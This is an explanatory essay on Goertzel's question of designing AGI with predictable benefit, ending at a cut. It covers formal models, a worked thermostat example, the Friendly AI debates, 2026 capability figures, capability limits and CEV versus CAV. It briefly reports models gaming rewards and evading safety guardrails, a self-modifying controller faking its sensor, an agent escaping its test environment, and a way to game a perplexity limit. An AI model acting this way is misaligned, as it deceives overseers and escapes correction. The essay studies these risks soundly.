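# Designing Artificial General Intelligence Whose Benefit to Humans and Other Sentient Beings Can Be Predicted

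## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can pursue goals across most of the domains humans can handle, at human level or above. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) defines AGI more loosely as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Narrow AI systems pursue a smaller range of goals and work best in settings that people have prepared for them. The makers of a chess program need to know little beyond how well it plays, but the makers of a general system also need to know how it will affect people, including those who never chose to use it.

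On 14 March 2010, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and co-founder of the OpenCog line of AGI software, asked in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (Goertzel, 2010) how one might build an AGI whose "beneficialness to humans and other sentient beings" people could predict with some reliability. A sentient being, here, is one that can have experiences that are good or bad for it. Goertzel used "predictable" to mean statistically predictable, given what people know about the system and the world at a particular time. A prediction can therefore be sound even if the outcome is bad, just as rain can fall on a day with a 5% chance of it. A prediction can also stop being valid when somebody learns something new.

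### The problem in symbols

Goertzel wrote the problem down as two equations and two functions. The equations describe how a system and its surroundings change together, one step at a time. The first is for the system:

S(t+1) = q(S(t), E(t))

The second is for the environment:

E(t+1) = r(S(t), E(t))

S(t), read "S of t", is the complete state of the system at time t, including its program and memory. E(t) is the state of the environment, which means everything outside the system that matters to the problem. In the first line, a rule q determines the system's next state from the present states of the system and the environment. In the second line, a rule r does the same for the environment's next state. Goertzel noted that the environment is best modelled as stochastic (having chance in it) and not fully known, so r gives probabilities for the possible next states, and not all of those probabilities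 are known.

The objective function, or goal, G(E(t), ..., E(t+s)), assigns a number to a stretch of the environment's history, from time t to s steps later. Higher numbers are better. The constraints, C(E(t), ..., E(t+s)), are conditions that the same stretch must meet. Together, G and C have to capture the intuitive notion of "beneficialness". A designer could fold C into G, for instance as a heavy penalty, but there are many ways to do that, and Goertzel kept them separate so that one could try different combinations.

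Both functions take only E as input, so a system's score depends on what happens around it, whatever it was trying to do. G is the designer's measure, and the equations don't require S to contain a copy of G or any goal at all. A policy is the rule a system uses to turn its observations into actions. The equations have no separate letter for the policy because it is part of how S works.

### A heating controller

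Take a controller that switches one radiator on and off. Its environment is a single number, the temperature T of a room in degrees Celsius, updated every ten minutes. The system is a single bit, 1 for on and 0 for off. Its policy is to switch on if the room is below 19, switch off if it is above 21, and otherwise leave the radiator as it is. That policy is q. For r, suppose the radiator adds 2 degrees per step and the room loses a twentieth of the difference between its own temperature and that of the outside air, A:

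T(t+1) = T(t) − 0.05 × (T(t) − A) + 2 × S(t)

Let A be 0, and start the room at 18 with the radiator off. The temperature then runs 18, 17.1, 18.2, 19.3, 20.4, 21.3, 22.3, 21.2, 20.1, 19.1, 18.1, 17.2. It overshoots at both ends because each decision takes a step to have an effect. If G is the share of readings between 18 and 22, the controller scores 9 out of 12, and if C is "never above 30", it complies.

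A designer can also predict the range of later readings. The hottest case starts from a reading of exactly 21 with the radiator on. The controller leaves it on, and the next reading is 21.95. The controller then turns the radiator off, but the heat already on its way brings the room to 22.85 before the room starts to cool. Starting from 19 with the room cooling, the same reasoning gives a low of 17.15. After the first few steps, the room stays between 17 and 23 for as long as the controller runs.

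That holds while A is 0. On a night of −25, the radiator runs constantly and the room settles at 15, so G drops to zero. The controller followed its policy and the arithmetic was correct, but the prediction relied on a wrong assumption about the weather. The radiator can hold the room at 18 only while the outside air is at −22 or warmer. If local records show that one night in 1,000 is colder than that, we can predict that the radiator will keep the room at 18 on 999 nights in 1,000, which is the kind of prediction Goertzel had in mind.

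### A system that is general and can rewrite itself

Suppose the controller can now edit its own thresholds to raise its score. If it sets both to 20, the room swings between about 18 and 22, and after the first few steps every reading counts towards G. This is a simple case of self-modification, and it does what the designer wanted. But the earlier prediction no longer holds, because it assumed thresholds of 19 and 21. To predict how such a controller will behave, the designer has to predict which edits it will make, including any edits to the part that chooses edits, if it can change that too. Some edits could be harmful. The controller only has access to the room's temperature through a thermometer, so a program that always reported 20 degrees would get the maximum score on every reading while the room froze.

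Goertzel argued that his equations can describe self-modification even though q and r never change, because one may take q and r to be the laws of physics and consider only systems that don't revise those. In the controller that edits itself, for example, the thresholds that belonged to q in the first version belong to S, and q is only the fixed hardware that runs whatever program S holds. Goertzel also offered an alternative equation, S(t+1) = S(t)[S(t)], in which the next system is whatever the present system produces when applied to itself, but he doubted that it added much.

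Generality makes the problem harder. One line of algebra can describe a room, but the environment of a system that writes software, gives advice and spends money includes the people who respond to it, and no one can write down r for them. G is also no longer a temperature band. Goertzel called the problem "uncomputably" hard in the general case, meaning that no program could solve every instance of it, so he asked whether it could be solved feasibly and approximately for some subclass of systems, given the particular G and C of interest. This narrower question helps because designers choose what to build. They don't need to predict the effects of every possible AI if they can find a useful one whose effects are predictable.

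### Policies that nobody wrote

The controller's policy is legible because a person wrote it. Much of early AI worked the same way. Goertzel, writing with colleagues, recalls that the academic field of the late 1970s and early 1980s seemed to consist mainly of rule-based systems, and that hand-coding all the knowledge a human-like mind needs struck him as absurd. He also doubted rules for good conduct. In an essay on the morality of AGI, Goertzel (2002) argued that a complex, self-organising system might delete the moral rules its programmers had put in, or reinterpret the words in them.

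Today's models get their behaviour from training. A model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the errors on that batch would have been slightly smaller. Later stages train the model's conduct and skills. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes this as a primary training method. The developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they don't write the policy, which ends up spread across the parameters.

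This seriously limits prediction. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) used the chess computer Deep Blue to show what inspection can reveal. Someone who reads its program can't tell whether it will beat Kasparov, but might learn that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Programmers wrote the code for that search, whereas a trained model has no such passage to look up. The model's training score is also only a stand-in for G, and Mills reports that more capable models become better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails when cheating increases the reward.

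### Where the question stood in 2010

The best-known work related to Goertzel's question was "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky had framed the underlying issue as whether creating a mind equal to or greater than a human's would benefit the world. People often summed up his answer as a call for "provably Friendly" AI. That label is a little unfair. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* reports a failed search for that exact phrase in Yudkowsky's writing, though a reader later found "provably correct Friendly AI" in a post of October 2008.

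The first version of Goertzel's post also got the idea wrong, and Yudkowsky corrected it in a comment. Yudkowsky wanted proofs that the AI will try to maximise a given goal function and will keep that property as it rewrites itself. These proofs would cover what happens inside the computer, and he did not expect a proof that the outcome in the physical world would be good. Proof was appealing because the AI might change itself many times. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI that makes a million successive code changes without any of them being catastrophic. In a 2005 comment that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky had written that if the logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change helps, provided a mathematical model of the idea.

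Goertzel had a weaker but broader goal, which was good odds of a good outcome in the world outside the computer. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) later called any method of guaranteeing friendliness unlikely and looked for ways to improve the odds. But nobody had a way to work out those odds. Goertzel had conceded this in 2002, when he discussed how a goal system with friendliness at the top might go wrong under self-modification. He thought the chances of that were extremely high and Yudkowsky apparently thought they were fairly low, but both were relying on intuition, and there was no general system on which to test the question.

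### General systems in December 2026

Something close to an artificial general intelligence now exists. AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor, finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation group METR tracks this ability with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how many hours an expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put this figure at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human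 Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

These systems perform unevenly, however. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the actual work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The most likely reason for this unevenness is that reinforcement learning works best where a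 computer can check the answer. Whether such systems already count as AGI depends on how much weight one gives to judgment.

Anthropic and OpenAI also hold unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones, according to the more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills, and an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Outsiders who want to predict the effects of the most capable systems therefore have to work from weaker ones.

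Models do a growing part of the work of building their successors, which is an indirect form of self-modification. They don't yet rewrite themselves unattended. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. In Goertzel's terms, S(t) is helping a company's staff produce S(t+1).

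### What an answer has to fix

Goertzel's formulation leaves three things unspecified. The first is the content of G and C, which must settle whose good counts and how much. His candidate was "coherent aggregated volition", which combines the goals and beliefs that a population actually holds. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" instead starts from what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The second is the standard for "predictably", which could be a proof about a program, a probability for an event in the world or a track record of past forecasts, each resting on different assumptions. The third is the design of S, which is needed because the problem has no general solution for an arbitrary system.

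For the heating controller, all of this was settled before anyone switched it on: the comfort of whoever is in the room, a range of temperatures given the weather, and two thresholds. For a general system, these choices conflict. Predicting a G that covers every sentient being would require a model of the world that nobody has, while a G as narrow as a temperature range would be easy to predict but would leave out most of what people want to know.

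## Why a designer would need to know the effects in advance

If the designer of the heating controller misjudges the weather, the mistake is easy to correct. When the room settles at 15 degrees on a very cold night, the occupant puts on a jumper and the designer fits a bigger radiator. People learn about most products by using them and correcting the faults, so predicting those faults only saves some trouble.

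The argument that a general system is different starts from the possibility that some of its effects could be irreversible, and that it may act faster, or in more places, than people can correct. Its design determines much of what it does, so the designer can address those effects beforehand. On this argument, the designer therefore needs evidence of benefit before the system acts.

### Effects that nobody can undo

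The claim about irreversibility is only that such harm is possible, and people who disagree about much else accept it. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) argued about many subjects, including probability theory and telepathy. But Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, began by listing points they seemed to agree on, including that AGI is a potential existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity.

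Smaller effects can be permanent too. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take back the copies people have made. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company at first held back GPT-2, an early text model, because it feared malicious uses.

Goertzel pointed out in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a 2010 essay on the IEET's website, that nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI, like AGI, could destroy humanity. Yet biologists don't stop all work until they can forecast its effects. The possibility of permanent harm is a reason for care, but the case for a stricter requirement depends on how likely the harm is and whether people could step in.

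### Speed and reach

Correcting a system takes time. Somebody has to notice the problem, find the cause, get permission to stop the system, and repair the damage. The heating controller makes one decision every ten minutes in one room, so its owner can easily keep up. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and because they all have the same parameters, they all have the same flaws.

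The extreme case is a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself and becomes vastly more intelligent before people can intervene. In 2010, Goertzel thought this was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds. He thought it was very unlikely to happen before a system had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual.

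AI has advanced gradually so far, and society has had time to react. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that daily life went on much as before after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test. But Goertzel's precondition is much closer to being true than it was in 2010. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI was becoming harder for people to understand and control, and that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention. That month OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its test environment (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). People were able to stop the work in that case. Whether they can keep doing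 so depends on how well they monitor the systems as well as on how fast the systems act, so better monitoring would weaken this step of the argument.

### What the design settles

A forecast made from the design is only as reliable as the link between design and behaviour. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky first consider a toaster, whose maker pictures bread and a heating element. The purpose of making toast exists only in the maker's head, so if you put a cloth inside, it may catch fire.

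The programmers of Deep Blue couldn't enter a good move for every chess position because there are too many positions, and a table of their own best moves would have played no better than they did. They gave up knowing its individual moves in advance, but had good reason to expect that those moves would tend to lead to a win. Anyone who wants a system to outperform its designers also has to give up knowing exactly what it will do at each step.

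Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the designer of an AGI would have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, roughly as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans", and the system would have to work out those consequences itself. They compare the designer to an engineer who promises that an aeroplane is very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They admit that this sounds bad, but find it hard to see what other guarantee would be possible. On their account, a good design specifies what the system is trying to do but not its individual actions.

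The link is looser still with trained models. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution", a long description of the values and behaviour it wants. In introducing *Claude's Constitution*, the company says that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour but that Claude might not always live up to it.

A design also doesn't determine who will use the system. Goertzel was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGI for destruction than about hard takeoffs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). So the third step holds if "design" includes the training, the safeguards and the decision about who gets access, as well as the program itself.

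### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a system will turn out well with probability p and bring a benefit B, or else turn out badly and bring a loss L. On average, starting it is worth

p × B − (1 − p) × L

which is better than nothing when p is greater than L / (B + L). If people can correct mistakes quickly, L is small. With a loss one ninth the size of the benefit, the designer needs p to be above 10%, and a hunch will nearly do. With a loss nine times the benefit, p has to be above 90%. Irreversibility and speed matter because they raise L, and with it the amount of evidence that a designer needs.

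Waiting can also do harm. Let W be that harm, such as deaths from diseases the system would have cured, minus the value of what people learn in the meantime. If B is the benefit of success and L is the loss from failure, going ahead is justified only when the probability of success exceeds (L − W) / (B + L). With B at 1 and L at 9, raising W from 0 to 4 lowers this threshold from 90% to 50%. If waiting does slightly more good than harm, so that W is −0.5, the threshold is 95%. Someone who counts extinction as an infinite loss gets a threshold of 100%, which no real evidence could meet because, as Amodei says, we can never reduce risks to precisely zero.

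Prediction is desirable because a better estimate of p improves the decision whatever the other numbers are. The claim that nobody should build a general system without a prediction is much stronger, and requires L to be enormous and W to be small by comparison. It also requires that people can get the evidence without building the system, since otherwise the claim would rule out the research needed to make the prediction.

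### Predictability for the people affected

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want predictability for a reason unrelated to catastrophe. When an algorithm takes over a social function, the people it governs need to be able to predict it. They compare this to the legal principle of *stare decisis*, under which judges follow precedent whenever possible. People can only write contracts if they know how courts will enforce them, though an engineer might be baffled by a principle that ties the future to the past while everything else improves. On this view, the purpose of law is to provide a predictable environment in which citizens can improve their own lives, even if it doesn't find the best answer every time.

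They also describe a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to assess mortgage applications. The bank has hidden the applicants' race from the algorithm, yet approvals for black applicants keep falling. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a more transparent method, an auditor might discover that the algorithm uses the addresses of applicants who were born in or used to live in poor areas.

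This argument requires predicting individual decisions. Someone worried about extinction needs to know only that a system's actions, whatever they are, will almost certainly not end in disaster, but a mortgage applicant needs to know what the bank will do with their application and what would change the answer. Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would play to win, but not which moves it would make. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that an AGI's specific behaviour may be unpredictable even if its programmers do everything right, so a safe AGI could still make a poor judge or loan officer.

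The analogy has limits, because a predictable decision can still be unjust, as when a bank rejects everyone from certain streets. Predictability can also make a system easier to manipulate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want algorithms to resist manipulation, and give the example of a scanner that looks for bombs in airline luggage. A passenger who can predict what the scanner will miss could get a bomb past it. The case for predictability is strongest where people have a legitimate need to plan around a decision, as with loans, benefits and contracts.

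### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's 2010 essay attacked the stronger claim, which he called the "Scary Idea", that pressing on towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He attributed it to people in and around the Singularity Institute. Some of their sympathisers had been telling him in blog comments that his project amounted to killing everybody.

Goertzel couldn't find a clear argument for the idea, so he put one together from four claims:

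- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift into having little respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff from any design that isn't provably friendly would probably produce a system with no respect for humans' right to exist.

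He accepted that the conclusion would follow from these claims. He found the one about random minds reasonably plausible, though it matters little by itself because developers don't pick minds at random. He doubted the rest. He argued that human values are probably robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. This reply is weak because gradual change among people is little evidence of what happens when a powerful machine pursues an inexact copy of those values. He answered the last claim better, saying that he had no strong sense of the probability and that nobody had carefully argued for a high one. He also doubted that anyone could build a practical AGI that was provably safe.

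Goertzel's alternative was to build early-stage systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their ethics along with their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from what they found. Humanity would then decide together whether to create a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" that would guard against dangerous technology. Goertzel also wanted knowledge before the most dangerous step, but he would have let the work go much further before requiring it, and he would have accepted an ordinary scientific theory instead of the proof his opponents wanted.

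Anyone who believes the Scary Idea will answer that an early-stage system might itself take off. Developers have since built many early-stage general systems without a hard takeoff, which supports Goertzel on that point. But the collective decision hasn't happened, and companies are choosing the next steps while competing with one another.

Goertzel stood by the essay in 2012. Muehlhauser said he too wished the Institute had written up its positions as a formal argument. Goertzel replied that his main complaint was with some of the positions themselves, which seemed "almost certainly WRONG". He added that he couldn't debate them properly until somebody wrote them down. The lack of a write-up was a good reason not to be confident in the Scary Idea, though it didn't show the idea was false.

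Goertzel thought that delay would let people die of diseases that an advanced AGI might cure, and he joked that anyone who put off beneficial AGI over speculative worries was killing his grandma. Goertzel and Pitt added that careful developers should move early, before better technical infrastructure lets less scrupulous people rush ahead. Both points increase W in the formula. But the deaths count toward W only to the extent that the AGI would have prevented them, which depends on p.

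### Learning from use

OpenAI releases its systems in steps and learns from each one, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and says that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It says sudden jumps would require developers to treat today's models with far more caution than their power seems to justify, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

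There are good reasons for this approach. No test team would think of everything that hundreds of millions of users will try, and problems like the cloth in the toaster turn up in use. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the assumption of continuity is far too strong. He thinks there have already been several discontinuities, and that many current trends in AI behaviour would reverse, perhaps suddenly, in sufficiently capable systems. If so, a good record with weaker models would be a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave.

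Even if progress is smooth, people can learn from a failure only if they can still fix things afterwards. Deployment is an excellent way to find small, frequent problems but a terrible way to find one that can happen only once. OpenAI's position is compatible with both points. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the upside was so great that stopping development permanently was neither possible nor desirable. But the company's *Our principles* anticipates periods in which it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going any further.

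### Rules and judgement

The easiest way to make a system predictable is to give it rules, and the objection is that rules work badly in situations their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a choice between clear rules and good judgement applied in context. It says that rules make behaviour more transparent and predictable in advance, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. Even so, most of the document isn't rules. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports the law professor's view that many parts offer broad principles, alongside ranked priorities and a set of hard constraints.

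OpenAI took a similar direction when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five core values and drops much of the earlier guidance on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it keeps firm safety boundaries and a "chain of command" that determines which instructions take priority when they conflict.

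The main difference between the two companies is that Anthropic starts with values, knowledge and wisdom, and expects safe and beneficial behaviour to follow, while OpenAI starts with faithfulness to human intent. A user of an OpenAI model can therefore predict whose instructions should prevail, even without knowing what the model will do with them. A user's predictions about Claude depend more on how well the user understands the character Anthropic is aiming for.

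Examples could help people predict a model's judgement, but only if they are hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

Losing judgement is a good objection to governing everything by rules, but a weak one to having a few rules for irreversible acts, where a wrong exception could do far more harm than a needless refusal. A model that must ask before deleting the only copy of a database will sometimes be annoying, but its owner knows it will ask and can plan for that.

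### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each one, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

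Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Take a passage made up of N pieces of text, and let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ... + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum for models. Pachocki had suggested such limits about a week earlier, when he published OpenAI's own figures.

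On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with his company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

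The measure is also open to cheating. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could do without the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, so it looks useless by this measure. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then advance rapidly once it loosened. They still favour the proposal because even a temporary delay gives more time and a crude standard can be improved.

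Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman haven't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but a limit would need those details to be binding.

The gap is larger for safety. Perplexity gives some indication of how capable a model is but doesn't measure whether its effects will be good, so the evidence of benefit would have to come from the safeguards. Requiring that people can monitor the model is a sensible first step, because it keeps mistakes correctable and so reduces how much anyone has to predict. Nobody has yet said what would count as adequate for the later limits.

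## Beneficial to whom: humans, animals and other minds

Nobody can judge whether safeguards are adequate without deciding whom they should protect, and from what. Similarly, a prediction that a system will be beneficial is incomplete unless it specifies who should benefit. Suppose an AI system takes over a country's egg farms, and its designer correctly predicted all of the following effects. The system makes eggs cheaper, which raises the welfare of 1 million people by 1 unit each. It does this partly by crowding the hens, which lowers the welfare of 100 million hens by 0.1 unit each.

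The people gain 1 million units in total and the hens lose 10 million. If w is the weight of a hen's unit compared with a person's, the net result is

1,000,000 − 10,000,000 × w

With w at 0, the system produces a gain of 1 million units. At 0.05 the gain is 500,000, at 0.1 it is zero, and at 1 the system does 9 million units of net harm. Two people could agree on every fact about the farms and still disagree about whether the system was beneficial, because they disagree about w. Anyone who predicts benefit has to say beforehand which beings count, how much they count, and what the units measure.

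### Four possible measures

Satisfied preferences, meaning how far people get what they choose or say they want, are the easiest kind of benefit to measure. People reveal preferences whenever they buy something or rate a model's answer, and systems can learn from that behaviour. By this measure the egg system is a success, since shoppers bought the eggs and nobody recorded the hens' preferences. But people can choose by mistake. Some shoppers may buy the eggs only because they wrongly believe that the hens live outdoors.

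Welfare means how well a life goes for the one living it, so a measure of welfare can include hens. Researchers can count a hen's injuries and see what it will work to obtain. They have no instrument for comparing a unit of a hen's welfare with a unit of a person's, so the measure needs a value for w.

Idealised preferences are what people would want if they were better informed and had thought harder. Shoppers who had spent a week in an egg farm's sheds might demand more space for the hens, or might still prefer cheap eggs. To use this measure, a designer has to predict what these hypothetical, better-informed people would want.

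The least demanding measure is whether the system avoids a catastrophe. The egg system passes easily if "catastrophe" means a disaster for humans. People with very different values can agree that it passes, but this measure leaves out nearly everything they might say for or against the farms.

### What Fred would want

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known measure based on idealised preferences. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and gave him box A wouldn't be helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is to get box B, and "extrapolating" means working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

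In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but his real motive is hatred, and he made up the justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he grew in that direction, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

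An AI following CEV would extrapolate everyone's volition in this way and act where the results agree. It would weigh how strong and clear each preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be less willing to act on an extrapolation that could come out in many different ways ("spread"), contradicted itself ("muddle"), or would be hard to explain to the person today ("distance"). As these problems grew, instructions to do something should lose force much faster than warnings against doing it. If humanity's volition turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

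Goertzel objected by changing the example from a murder to a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy, but an examination of his mind shows that she reminds him of his mother. Fred believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry and hopes to outgrow lust, and the extrapolated Fred is disgusted by the match. By the same reasoning that ruled out killing Steve, marrying Susie isn't part of Fred's volition. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that worked out his wishes this way and then imposed them on him. He also doubted that there is a single extrapolated Fred, since many future Freds are possible and the answer may depend on how the AI averages them.

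This is a good objection because the marriage hurts nobody else. Steve's life is a reason to stop the murder whatever Fred's volition is, but the only reason to forbid the marriage is the extrapolation. Yudkowsky is more cautious about positive steps than about vetoes, but that doesn't help here because forbidding a wedding is a veto. A better defence is that CEV acts on wishes that people share, and most people would presumably want Fred to choose his own wife. That is probably right, but it is a guess about what extrapolated people would want, and we have no way to check it.

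### Combining the goals people already have

Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), uses "volition" in the ordinary sense. Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie. Goertzel starts with each person's goals and beliefs, which he takes together because what a goal means in practice often depends on what the person believes. The AI then searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that does as well as possible on four criteria:

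- Consistency: its parts don't contradict one another.
- Compactness: it has a short description.
- Similarity: on average, it is close to the sets that people actually hold.
- Evidence: there is good support for its beliefs.

Fred's wish to kill Steve goes into the calculation, but it should have little effect on the result because Steve's wish to live and everybody else's opinion of murder go in too. The criteria can conflict. If most people hold a false belief, keeping it does better on similarity but worse on evidence, so somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts.

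Even "on average" can mean several things. Suppose three villagers want to leave 0, 0 and 10 of their ten shared fields to wildlife. The compromise with the smallest average distance from their wishes is 0 fields. Minimizing the average squared distance gives 3.3, and minimizing the largest distance gives 5. Goertzel considered this freedom to choose a feature, and suspected that CEV would have just as much of it if anyone described it as precisely. For prediction, it matters most that the designer makes these choices before seeing the results.

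CAV is easier to predict than CEV because it starts from goals that people already have. Goertzel thought researchers could test it on simple software agents with existing tools, but he admitted it would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. CAV is meant for systems that benefit "humans and other sentient beings", yet it draws its goals from a population of intelligent agents, such as humanity. If that population includes only humans, other animals, such as hens, count only as much as humans care about them.

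### Who gets a say

Animals can't state their preferences in words or rate a model's answers. A language model, by contrast, can say that it is suffering, but this is poor evidence that it is, because the model learned to write from people who do suffer. Researchers have not settled which artificial systems, if any, are sentient.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's idea, limits the extrapolation to people alive today. It gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, we could be wrong that they matter, and if we are right, our extrapolated selves will realise it and protect them. Second, extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as ruling over other animals that suffer. Third, some people don't care about animals, and it seems fair that those who do should use some of their own influence to protect them.

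According to Arbital, a small group could succeed at this because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists. That depends on a voting method that gives more weight to strong preferences, which can be dangerous. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning that he credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose bargaining starts from the threat of picking a dictator at random, and 1% of people would create a hell that is 100 times as bad as everyone else's ideal world is good. For everyone else, the expected value of a random dictator is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would rather get nothing, which is worth 0, so the 1% could demand everything.

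It is also far from certain that extrapolated humans would care enough about animals. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Dickens (2026) recalls being fairly confident a decade ago that they would, but no longer knows what to think. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* raises the possibility that some people who love nature would want to keep it as it is. Wild animals would then go on starving and eating one another.

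### Adding animals to the extrapolation

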